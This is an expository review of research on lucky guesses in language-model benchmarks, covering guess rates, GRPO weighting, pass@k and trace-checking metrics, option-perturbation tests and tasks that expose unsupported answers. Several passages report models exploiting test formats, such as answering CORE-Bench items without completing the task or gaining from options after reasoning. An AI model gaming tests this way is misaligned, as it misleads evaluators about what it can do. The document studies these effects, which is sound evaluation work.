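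| Form of the answer | Share of problems | Estimated guess rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole number from −10 to 10 | 24.41% | 4.76% |
| Other whole number from −100 to 100 | 22.99% | 0.50% |
| Simple fraction | 7.51% | 1.00% |
| One of a short list of possibilities | 0.62% | 20.00% |
| Percentage | 0.42% | 0.99% |

The total depends heavily on the cutoff. The estimate for the second row is 1 in 201, which reaches 0.5% only after rounding. The estimate for fractions is based on about 100 possibilities, but there are 235 positive fractions in lowest terms with numerators and denominators up to 20, even without counting whole numbers, which would put the guess rate at 0.4% or lower. If neither form counted as bounded, the share would fall from 56% to about 25%.

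The average guess rate is also low. If the rates in the table are weighted by how common each form is, a guesser who knew the form of every answer would be right about 1.5% of the time. A program that always answered "2" would be right more often, 2.69% of the time, because some numbers are much more common than others. The ten most common answers together cover 20.6% of the problems, so picking one of the ten at random would be right only about 2% of the time. Wang and colleagues incorrectly describe 20.6% as the score from such a random pick.

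Even a low chance of guessing correctly matters when a model can solve very few problems. Suppose the answers are whole numbers from −10 to 10 and the model guesses uniformly whenever it can't solve a problem. If it solves 90% of the problems, about 0.5% of its correct answers are guesses. If it solves 5%, nearly half are. Repeated attempts also give the model more chances to guess correctly, which raises pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct.

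Guessing may help explain why broken traces are more common on hard problems. Models solve fewer of these problems, so guesses can make up a larger share of their correct answers. This can happen even though fewer hard problems have bounded answers, which are easier to guess. In MATH, the share of bounded answers falls from 69.2% at the easiest level to 45.9% at the hardest.

Guesses can make up a large share of a small model's correct answers, even on ordinary multiple-choice tests. The 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 31.9% on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems with five options. Wang and colleagues estimate that 53.4% of those correct answers were guesses. The model scored 59.4% on SAT mathematics questions, which have four options, and they estimate that 22.8% of its correct answers there were guesses.

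### How training can magnify a lucky guess

Lucky guesses also affect what a model learns. In reinforcement learning for mathematics, the model attempts each training problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method, weights each attempt by how its reward compares with the rewards of other attempts at the same problem.

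Suppose that one of sixteen attempts is correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The average reward is −0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. The correct attempt is 1.875 above the average, or 3.87 standard deviations, so its weight is 3.87. In general, the weight of a correct attempt is

√(number wrong / number correct),

which is √15 in this case. If eight of the sixteen attempts are correct, each gets a weight of only 1.

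GRPO applies an attempt's weight to its whole text, so a lucky guess reinforces the broken trace along with the answer. On a four-option question, sixteen blind guesses would produce four correct answers on average. A single success in sixteen is below that average, yet GRPO gives it the largest weight a correct attempt in a group of that size can get. Wang and colleagues call the part of the weight that comes from guessing the "spurious advantage". When an answer is almost impossible to guess, the same large weight is useful, because a rare success probably reflects reasoning that the model seldom manages.

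The proposed correction, SignBalance, gives every correct attempt a weight of 1 and splits an equal total negative weight evenly among the wrong ones. With one success in sixteen, the correct attempt gets 1 and each wrong attempt gets −1/15. This removes the extra weight for rare successes, whether they come from luck or good reasoning. The method still rewards lucky guesses and doesn't identify them. It also gives rare failures more weight. If fifteen attempts are correct and one is wrong, the wrong one gets −15, compared with −3.87 under GRPO.

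Wang and colleagues trained the small Qwen2.5 model with both methods. SignBalance raised its average over eight mathematics benchmarks from 34.2% to 36.6%. The gains were largest where answers are easy to guess. Accuracy rose from 29.5% to 35.4% on AQuA and from 65.6% to 71.9% on the SAT questions, though the SAT percentages match 42 and 46 correct answers out of 64, so that gain may be only four questions. On MATH-500, which requires free-form answers, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 53.6%. With a 3-billion-parameter model and a partly different set of benchmarks, the average rose by only one point, and MATH-500 accuracy improved slightly.

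This pattern fits the idea that GRPO magnifies guesses, but the evidence is limited. DAPO, an existing variant of GRPO, averaged 36.3% on the small model, almost as high as SignBalance. More importantly, accuracy doesn't measure whether the model guesses less. That would require checking whether more of its correct answers come with sound traces, and Wang and colleagues compare traces for only two problems. In both, the GRPO-trained model derived the right answer but chose the wrong letter, which is the opposite of a correct answer with a broken trace.

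### Which correct answers were guesses?

Even with an accurate guess rate, the correction only estimates a proportion over many questions. In the four-option example, it attributes about 20 of the model's 40 correct answers to guessing but doesn't identify which 20. The number is also uncertain, because a model that guessed on exactly 80 questions would usually get between 12 and 28 of them right.

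The three-parameter model would assign a higher probability of guessing to a weak model's correct answer on a hard question than to its correct answer on an easy one. But the only information it uses about each answer is whether it was right. If a model correctly answers two questions with the same parameters, one with a sound derivation and the other with a miracle step, both answers get the same probability of being a guess.

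## What do repeated attempts reveal?

A single correct answer may be a fluke, so researchers often let a model try each problem many times. The usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts has the correct final answer. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and a benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

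Researchers don't know p, so they sample n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. They then work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts would contain no correct answer, and subtract it from 1:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. When k equals n, one correct attempt in 1,024 is enough to count the problem as fully solved.

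With enough attempts, a model is likely to reach a correct answer by guessing. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that picks one at random is right 0.1% of the time, but it has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries. An informed guesser needs far fewer tries. If it gives the right number a 2% probability on each try, it has a 73% chance of being right at least once in 64 tries.

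*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) limits k to 32 because larger values reward repeated guessing. This limit only partly helps. A model that guesses correctly 2% of the time still has a 48% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 tries, and on a four-option question, 32 blind guesses will almost certainly include the right answer.

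### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning?

Pass@k is central to a dispute about what models learn from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks only the final answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their base models, the same models before this training. The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, on six benchmarks ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

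The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B before training solved 10.2% of a set of held-out competition problems on a single attempt and 69.1% within 256 attempts. After 450 training steps, it solved 28.3% on a single attempt but only 63.9% within 256. On AIME 2024, a trained 7B model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and its base model solved those 19 and four others.

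Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's traces, though they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that the base model already contains the reasoning and that training only makes it appear more often.

That conclusion depends on the base model's rare successes being real solutions. Yue and colleagues took several steps to guard against lucky guesses. They ran similar comparisons on programming tasks, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. They also read every trace that led to a correct answer on the hardest problems the models had solved, those with a success rate below 5%.

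| Hardest solved problems | Base model: problems with at least one sound trace | Trained model: problems with at least one sound trace |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, after filtering | 5 of 6, plus one unclear case | 4 of 6 |

To filter the AIME problems, Yue and colleagues asked the 7B base model to answer each one many times without a trace. They removed problems that it occasionally answered correctly, which left 18 of 30. They kept problems that it often answered correctly because they judged these to be probably easy, but recall would also produce a high success rate without a trace. The filter can also miss informed guesses, because a model may be able to narrow the range of answers only after it has written some reasoning.

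The hand checks also depend on how strict the reader is. Yue and colleagues print one base-model solution, which they selected from 2,048 attempts, as an example of a correct trace. The problem gives the numbers of residents of a town who own various things, and asks how many own all four. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then subtracts 437 and twice 234, but writes their total as 805 instead of 905. Both figures are 100 too low, so the errors cancel and the model reaches the correct answer, 73. The method is sound, but whether the trace is sound depends on whether the reader counts the two canceling errors against it.

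### Scoring the trace along with the answer

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied that pass@k gives base models credit for answers reached by bad reasoning. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same formula, but c counts only the attempts in which both the trace and the answer are correct.

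One of their examples shows how a base model can get such credit. An AIME problem asks for the probability that an octagon with corners randomly colored red or blue can be rotated so that every blue corner lands where a red one was. Qwen2.5-32B counted the colorings that work separately for each number of blue corners.

| Blue corners | Model's count | Correct count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
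| 2 | 20 | 28 |
| 3 | 40 | 56 |
| 4 | 46 | 22 |
| Total | 115 | 115 |

Three of the five counts are wrong, but the total and the final answer are right. It looks as if the model knew the total and adjusted the counts to fit. But the researchers only look at attempts with correct answers, and when those are rare, one would also expect to find errors that happen to cancel. We can't tell from the trace alone which happened here.

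Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning, on five benchmarks with up to 1,024 attempts. A smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged each trace three times. They reported results under three rules, which required one approval, a majority or all three.

The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every number of attempts on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 result is more convincing because the competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was much less clear on MATH-500 and on AMC 2023, an easier competition, where the base model soon found sound solutions too. It disappeared on the Minerva benchmark, which includes many physics problems.

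### How secure are the two results?

The reply depends on the judge's reliability. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested this judge and two larger ones on 720 correct solutions to competition and exam problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. A program made several altered copies of each solution. In one copy it changed a number in the middle of the trace, in another only the final answer, and in a third it replaced the correct answer with the same wrong number wherever it appeared. The table shows how often each judge approved the reasoning.

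| Version of the solution | Wen and colleagues' judge | Qwen3.6-35B | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90% | 98% | 93% |
| One number changed mid-trace | 92% | 98% | 93% |
| Wrong final answer only | 71% | 34% | 18% |
| Same wrong answer throughout | 62% | 54% | 25% |

Changing a number mid-trace had no noticeable effect on any of the judges. This may have been a mild edit, since Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check whether later steps used the number. The last two rows show more serious failures. The two larger judges approved more solutions when the wrong answer ran through the whole trace, so their verdicts depended largely on whether the trace and the answer agreed. The judge that Wen and colleagues used approved most of the wrong answers.

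A lenient judge is more likely to credit a model wrongly as the number of attempts grows. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer to one problem 50 times, each time with a flawed trace, and the judge wrongly approves each trace with probability 10%, independently. The judge will approve at least one of them 99.5% of the time, and one approval is enough to count the problem as solved. Requiring three approvals of the same trace helps only if the judge's mistakes vary from one reading to the next.

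The judges do respond to the trace, though. Qwen3.6 approved only 61.6% of the correct answers from Qwen2.5 models, against 94.8% of those from newer small models. The gap between pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 for the Qwen2.5 models was also similar across four judges, including the original one. The difference Wen and colleagues measured is therefore probably real, but it may reflect how complete the written solutions look as much as whether their steps are right. For the newer models, the average gap shrinks from 19.7 points to 4.1, so checking the trace now makes little difference.

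The opposing result is also less secure than its graphs suggest. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) retested nine publicly available trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one showed a statistically supported crossing, in which the trained model starts ahead of its base model but falls behind with more attempts. That crossing was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing many models.

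Token limits were part of the problem, because an attempt counts as wrong when the model runs out of space before stating an answer, and base models ran out more often. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, tests on the same 1,000 problems showed no crossing at a limit of about 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a supported one at 32,000.

With the longest limit and 1,060 new competition problems, Yang confirmed crossings for two 1.5B models, which led their base model by 7.6 and 11.4 points on one attempt but trailed it by about 2 points at 128 attempts. Yang found no supported loss for two 7B models, so the effect is small and depends on the model. Because Yang scored only final answers, lucky guesses could account for some of the base model's 2-point lead.

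### Does answer-only reward favor sound traces?

Wen and colleagues also offer a theorem about why training on final answers should improve reasoning. Let α be the probability of a correct answer when the trace is sound, and β the probability when it is broken. The theorem assumes that α is greater than β. If a share r of attempts have sound traces, the average reward is

μ = rα + (1 − r)β,

with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average GRPO weights in a large group of attempts are

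sound traces: (1 − r)(α − β) / σ,

broken traces: −r(α − β) / σ.

Whenever α exceeds β, the first is positive and the second is negative, so training should make sound traces more common even though no one checks them.

Suppose that 20 of 100 attempts have sound traces, and that the model answers correctly in 90% of attempts with sound traces (α) and 30% of those with broken ones (β). It then gets 18 correct answers from sound traces and 24 from broken ones. All 42 have the same weight, +1.18, so training reinforces a broken trace that ends in a correct answer as strongly as a sound one. The average weight is +0.97 for sound traces and −0.24 for broken ones, but the average for broken traces is negative only because 56 of the 80 end in a wrong answer.

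The assumption fails in the cases that matter most here. If the model recalls the answer, or computes it in its activations regardless of what it writes, then α and β are about equal and the reward favors neither sound nor broken traces. The theorem also groups all broken traces together. In the example above, a faulty shortcut that gives the right answer 95% of the time would have a positive average weight, so training would encourage it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce bad reasoning when it happens to produce correct answers.

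In the paper's own training run, the share of correct answers whose traces the judge approved rose from the earliest steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but the judge still found flaws in a substantial share of the traces.

Other experiments give less support to the theorem's conclusion. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), the share of attempts at 50 hard problems that reached a correct answer rose from 11.36% to 13.79% between training steps 40 and 100, while the share with both a correct answer and a trace the judge approved rose only from 9.01% to 9.57%. More than three-quarters of the improvement therefore came from correct answers whose traces the judge rejected.

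*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) found something similar in models that reason about images. Answer-only training raised accuracy on five benchmarks, but the share of answers that were both correct and consistent with the reasoning didn't change. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), a separate model tried to work out the answer from the trace alone, and this became harder on 17 tasks after training. All of these results are compatible with a correct theorem about the average weight, because the theorem doesn't establish how large the effect is or what happens on problems outside the training set.

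### Requiring more than one success

Another way to discount lucky guesses is to require a model to solve the same problem repeatedly. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) define Cover@τ as the share of problems that a model answers correctly in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. At τ = 0.8, a problem counts only if at least 80% of the attempts are correct.

A model that succeeds half the time on every problem has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that always succeeds on half the problems and never on the rest. At τ = 0.2, where a model covers a problem if it succeeds on at least 20% of attempts, the first model covers every problem and the second covers half. At τ = 0.8, the first covers none and the second still covers half.

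Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ. For one problem with success probability p,

1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫₀ᵖ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ.

The problem contributes to the integral at every τ up to p, which are exactly the thresholds at which Cover@τ counts it. Averaging over problems gives

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ.

When k is 1, every threshold τ gets the same weight. As k grows, the weight moves toward small thresholds. At k = 64, thresholds below 0.05 get 96% of the weight, so pass@64 mostly measures how many problems the model gets right at least occasionally.

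Dragoi and colleagues show how misleading this can be with probability problems from OMEGA, a collection of computer-generated mathematics problems. The test set has only 30 different answers. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reached a pass@k of 1 with 8,192 attempts. Picking at random from the 30 answers would do the same, with a 99% chance of success on any problem after only 136 attempts. The starting model's coverage dropped quickly as they raised τ, and it was already much lower at τ = 0.2.

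The pattern was similar on harder versions of five OMEGA tasks, which differed from the problems used in training. The starting model covered 14.9% of them at τ = 0.2 but only 1.1% at τ = 0.8. After GRPO training, the figures were 22.7% and 12.0%. Training made the model much more reliable, though these figures don't measure how it affected the set of problems the model could solve once in thousands of tries.

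### What consistency cannot show

A high threshold removes guesses that vary between attempts, but not guesses that the model repeats. Suppose a model has no information about the answers to 100 four-option questions but picks the same option for a given question on every attempt, and 25 of its picks happen to be correct. Its pass@k is 25% for every k, and its Cover@τ is 25% for every τ above zero, including 1. This is a realistic worry because Säuberli and colleagues found that many models put nearly all their probability on one option. A consistent score on such a test still needs a correction for guessing, or a check on whether the answers stay correct when the options change.

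Yang's results show that training can create this kind of fixed preference. The base version of one 1.5B model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. The trained version solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. On problems like the second, the trained model nearly always finished its reasoning and kept giving the same wrong answer, which was often the base model's most common mistake. A model could settle on a right answer in the same way, without ever deriving it.

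Consistently correct answers are hard to interpret because a model that has memorized an answer should also give it almost every time. Occasional correct answers are equally hard to interpret. If a problem has 1,000 equally likely answers and the model is right in 5 of 100 attempts, it is almost certainly not guessing blindly, since blind guessing would produce 0.1 correct answers on average. The model may have made an informed guess, or it may have a method that it usually fails to carry out.

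Dragoi and colleagues don't check traces, but they note that Cover@τ could be combined with a trace check. The check would remove consistent answers with broken traces, including many repeated guesses. It would also exclude hidden computation by definition. If a model silently worked out the right answer in every attempt but kept writing the wrong steps, it would score zero, as if it had never found the answer. A model that had memorized a textbook solution with all its steps would get a full score.

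## What happens when the set of possible answers is changed?

A model can repeat the same guess on every attempt, so consistency alone doesn't show that it can solve the problem. Researchers therefore keep the question and change the answer choices. A model that has solved the problem should still find the right answer, while a guessing model's success depends on which choices are listed. But most of these changes also make the question easier or harder for a model that isn't guessing.

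### Reordering, replacing and pairing the options

The simplest change is to shuffle the options. A model that always picks C, or has memorized only that the answer was C, will be right only when the correct option lands in that position. Shuffling doesn't affect a guess based on wording, such as picking the longest option. It can also make a model miss questions that it had good grounds to answer correctly, because option order affects models even when they aren't guessing.

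Adding wrong options, or distractors, doesn't always make guessing harder. MMLU is a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Its successor, MMLU-Pro, has up to ten options, with extra distractors written by GPT-4 Turbo, which lowers the success rate of a random guess from 25% to 10%. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro. The longer lists didn't lower its score, perhaps because the machine-written distractors were easy to recognize.

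New distractors can also spoil a question. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) found that MMLU-Pro's distractors lowered models' accuracy, but that some were implausible and others were also correct. If two options are correct and the answer key lists only one, a model can solve the problem and still be marked wrong.

A longer list of options can lower accuracy by more than guessing explains. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) compares five options with eleven and scores the reasoning separately from the chosen option. On GSM8K problems, GPT-4o did about equally well with both. With one of the prompts, Google's open model Gemma chose the right option about 22 percentage points less often from the longer list, though its reasoning accuracy fell by only 5 points. Even a model that guessed at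 random on every question would lose only 11 points (1/5 − 1/11), so the extra options must have lowered Gemma's accuracy in some other way.

Researchers can also split a five-option question into four pairs, each with the correct option and one distractor. A blind guesser has a 50% chance on each pair but only a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. An informed guesser who can rule out three distractors will get three pairs right and has a 50% chance on the fourth. The pairs show which distractors a model can't reject. But each pair is easier than the full question, so high accuracy on pairs doesn't mean the model could have answered the original.

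### A score for consistency

Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, combine these changes in a metric called CoRA (Consistency-Rebalanced Accuracy). They give the model 26 versions of each five-option question. These include the original, a shuffled copy, copies in which "none of the above" replaces each distractor in turn, pairs, and pairs with "none of the above" as a third option. If A is the accuracy on the original questions and F is the share of questions that the model gets right in every version, then

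consistency index = 1 − (A − F),

CoRA = A × consistency index.

They tested four models on 1,273 questions from American medical licensing exams.

| Model | Accuracy (A) | Right in every version (F) | CoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 73% | 74% |
| MedLlama3 | 74% | 18% | 32% |
| BioMedical Llama3 | 73% | 31% | 42% |
| BioMistral | 38% | 11% | 28% |

Cavalin and colleagues calculated the odds of success on ten five-option questions to show that blind guessing is very unlikely to produce full consistency. A blind guesser has a 62% chance of getting at least two right, a 0.6% chance of getting at least six right, and a chance of 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, of getting all ten right. Of the 26 versions, ten have five options, eight have three, and eight have two, so the chance of guessing every version right is about one in 16 trillion.

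These calculations assume that the guesses are independent, but the correct option is worded the same in every version. A model biased toward that wording for some irrelevant reason may choose it all 26 times.

CoRA is also a poor measure of how much a model knows. A blind guesser with 20% accuracy almost never gets every version of a question right, yet it still has a consistency index of 0.8 and a CoRA of 16%. BioMistral has a higher consistency index than MedLlama3 (0.73 against 0.44) because its accuracy was low to begin with, even though there are fewer questions that it gets right in every version. F is easier to interpret but strict. MedLlama3 was right in every version for 18% of the questions, but in at least 80% of the versions for 49%.

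The models in this study were prompted to give the letter first and the explanation afterwards. The results therefore describe answers given before any written reasoning. A model that reasons first might be more consistent.

### "None of the others"

In CoRA, "none of the above" is always wrong. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) instead replaces the correct option with "None of the other answers", which becomes the right choice. This is meant to prevent a model from getting the answer right by choosing an option that looks familiar, and to require it to reject all the others.

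The study covered 16 models, tested on 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 unpublished questions from Spanish university entrance exams, with each set in English and Spanish. Accuracy fell by an average of 57% on MMLU and 50% on the unpublished questions. These are relative drops, so a fall from 80% to 40% counts as 50%. Individual drops ranged from 10% to 93%. The table shows six models on MMLU in English.

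| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% |
| Llama-3-70B | 78% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% |

A blind guesser would score 25% on both versions. Six of the 16 models scored below that on the changed questions, so they must have been avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learn from ordinary tests that "none of the others" is rarely the right answer. This bias would lower a model's score even on questions it could answer.

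The new option also makes the task harder. A model that is fairly sure of the right answer can normally pick it without checking the rest. When that answer is missing, the model must be confident enough to reject every remaining option. Guides for writing exam questions advise against "none of the above", and Balepur and colleagues count it as a flaw in their audit of benchmarks. Sánchez Salido and colleagues didn't test people, so we don't know how much human scores would fall.

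Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret the drops as evidence that models rely on memory, but a model that has memorized "Paris" as the answer could still pass this test by choosing "none of the others" when Paris isn't listed. The drop was also large on the private questions, which models are unlikely to have seen. The paper reports larger drops in each set's original language, which would point to memory, but its averages show larger drops in translation. The drop on MMLU was 58.4% in Spanish and 56.9% in English, and the drop on the Spanish exams was 50.2% in English and 49.8% in Spanish.

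The two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-70B, had the smallest drops on MMLU in English. This suggests that checking each option in writing helps, but it doesn't show that the other models' original answers were guesses.

### Hiding the question

Researchers can measure how much the options reveal about the answer by hiding the question and showing only the options. A model that still beats chance must have found some clue in them. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model that scored 83% this way on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, where chance is 50%. It scored 51% on MMMU-Pro, a ten-option test about images, without the image or the question.

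These scores show that clues exist, but not that other models use them. Chandak and colleagues trained their model specifically to find such patterns. Without that training, it scored 23% rather than 41% on MMLU-Pro when given only the options. A model that can see the question may also not need the clues.

A model that answers correctly without seeing the question isn't always taking a shortcut, either. In an example from Balepur and colleagues, the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might infer from the other three, which are hard to dispose of, that the question is about recycling, and answer that question correctly. To distinguish these cases, Balepur and colleagues also ask models to guess the hidden question. They count a correct pick as a shortcut only if the model guesses the wrong question.

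Written reasoning doesn't make it easy to spot a guess made from the options alone. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), models reasoned about the options without the question and scored above chance. Their traces matched the options they chose, but GPT-5 read the traces and found no obvious sign of whether a choice was right.

The success rate without the question also varies between models. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), GPT-5.6 scored 18 points higher than Claude Sonnet on 400 legal questions when given only the options. When the prompt required Sonnet to reason, it wrote an average of 619 tokens instead of 4, but its accuracy rose only from 34.3% to 38.8%, which could be chance. A guess rate measured on one model may therefore be badly wrong for another.

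### Removing the options

Without options, a model has to produce the answer itself. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots with web search about that day's BBC News stories, once with five options and once without. Three language models graded the free-form answers against the correct ones, and all three agreed on 805 of the 850 answers. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70.2% to 71.1% without, depending on the grader. The gap ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini, but the ranking of the chatbots stayed the same.

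Blind guessing explains only a small part of this gap. With a guess rate of 20%, the classical correction lowers 86.9% to

(0.869 − 0.2) / 0.8 ≈ 83.6%.

That is about 3 points out of 16. The rest could come from informed guesses, since a chatbot that finds only part of a story may be able to rule out three or four options. But options also help in ways that have little to do with guessing. They show how precise the answer should be, they may suggest search terms, and people and models often recognize a fact they can't produce unaided.

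Chandak and colleagues tried to rule out one of these explanations, that questions become unclear without their options. They had people check questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and kept only those that were specific enough to have a single answer. This removed more than half the questions. On the GPQA-Diamond questions that remained, models still scored over 20 points lower without options.

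They also noticed that a model typically begins by solving the problem as if there were no options. If its answer isn't among them, it tries again or checks each option in turn. Suppose a model derives 14, sees only 10, 12, 16 and 18, and settles on 12, which is correct. Because 14 isn't listed, the model can tell that its derivation failed, so it picks an answer that the derivation doesn't support. Without options, it would have answered 14. Some broken traces may therefore result from the multiple-choice format.

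*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) varied when models saw the answer options, using 27 models and 15 benchmarks. When models could reason only before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores were a good guide to their performance on open questions. When they could also reason afterwards, large models did much better on multiple-choice questions than on open ones. This comparison is cleaner than removing the options, because the model has a list to choose from in both cases.

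Another approach is to show the model one option at a time and ask whether it is correct. The model gets credit only if it accepts the right option and rejects all the others. Chandak and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest problems in MATH. It scored about 50%, close to its 52% with free-form answers. But the two methods often disagreed about which problems the model had solved, so a method can get the overall score right and still misclassify many individual answers. Their agreement was only 0.43, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

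### Answers that are hard to guess

Another way to prevent lucky guesses is to ask questions with too many possible answers to guess from. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) collected 100 research-level mathematics questions whose answers could be numbers, polynomials or formulas. They required that a reader have no realistic chance of success by guessing several times without working out the details, but they acknowledge that several questions turned out to have very few possible answers.

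This matters most when models get many attempts. Stump and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 twenty attempts at each question, and it solved 44 of the 100 at least once. For 19 of those 44, at most three of the twenty attempts were right. Some of those 19 could be lucky guesses rather than rare real solutions, since twenty blind guesses among ten equally plausible answers have an 88% chance of including the right one. In later results, GPT-6 Astra solved 91 of the 100 with a single attempt at each, which guessing can't explain.

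An open-ended question may have fewer plausible answers than it seems to. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, found this in CORE-Bench, which asks AI agents to rerun the code behind published research and report details of the results. The answer is often a color or an axis label. Some models wrote "<0.05" for a p-value, a common result in scientific papers, and were right without completing the task. The benchmark also rejected reasonable answers, such as "light blue" for a line whose official color was "blue".

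A large answer prevents blind guessing but not searching. In the earlier example of six consecutive primes with a 32-digit product, a model could test candidates until one fit. Ren and colleagues found more shortcuts on questions asking for a whole number or the name of a substance than on those asking for a formula, though they treat this as only suggestive. But complex answers give a model more chances to make a small mistake at the end of a sound solution.

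### Two hidden facts behind one prompt

These methods estimate how often a model guesses, but they can't prove that a particular answer was lucky. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) designed tasks that make such proof possible. In one type, the model sees a table of five candidates and has to say whether exactly one meets every condition. One entry for a rival candidate is missing. If the missing entry is "no", only one candidate qualifies, and naming that candidate is correct. If it is "yes", two qualify, and the correct response is that no single answer is established.

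The model gets the same prompt in both versions. It can look up the missing entry with one tool call, and it is instructed not to make assumptions. If it names a candidate without looking up the entry, it will be right in one version and wrong in the other. A program can detect these unsupported answers without access to the missing entry, by trying every possible value and checking whether the correct answer changes.

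Bronder tested Qwen3-32B on 64 cases where the missing entry mattered. The model gave 21 unsupported answers, of which 10 were wrong and 11 were right by luck. It answered 54 of the 64 cases correctly, but only 43 of those answers had support. When the program supplied the missing entry, the model corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept the 11 lucky ones, which now had support.

In a larger experiment, 33 of 512 responses were unsupported. Bronder resumed each of these conversations from the model's answer and continued it in different ways. The model withdrew its answer in all 33 cases when given evidence against it, but never when given an uninformative reply of the same length. This shows that the model responded to the evidence and not merely to a second chance. However, the tasks are artificial, and the other model tested, Gemma 4, looked up the entry every time.

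The design also rules out hidden computation as an explanation for the lucky answers, because computation can't recover a fact the model hasn't seen. The method therefore doesn't work for most mathematics problems, where the prompt contains everything needed to find the answer and a model could have worked it out without showing how.

### Letting the model decline

The possible answers can also include "I don't know." If wrong answers aren't penalized, declining can't raise a model's score, so this option removes guesses only when the model chooses it. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, models that couldn't see the question still scored above chance when they had this option.

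Ren and colleagues combined the option to decline with an instruction not to take shortcuts. They tested four versions on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The strictest version required the model to state its planned derivation before it began and to mark each key step as derived or guessed. The third column of the table shows the number of correct answers whose derivations the panel of judges accepted as sound.

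| Instruction | Correct | Correct with a sound derivation | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5% | 34.7% | 0% |
| Explain the grading rule | 39.8% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Avoid a list of shortcuts | 38.3% | 34.8% | 13.2% |
| Show that the answer must be right | 37.6% | 34.1% | 16.5% |
| Plan first and mark guesses | 33.3% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

Forbidding shortcuts lowered accuracy, and the share of sound derivations stayed about the same or dropped slightly. Ren and colleagues conclude that there was little hidden ability to recover. They argue that if the models had been able to solve these problems properly, they would have produced more sound derivations once shortcuts were forbidden.

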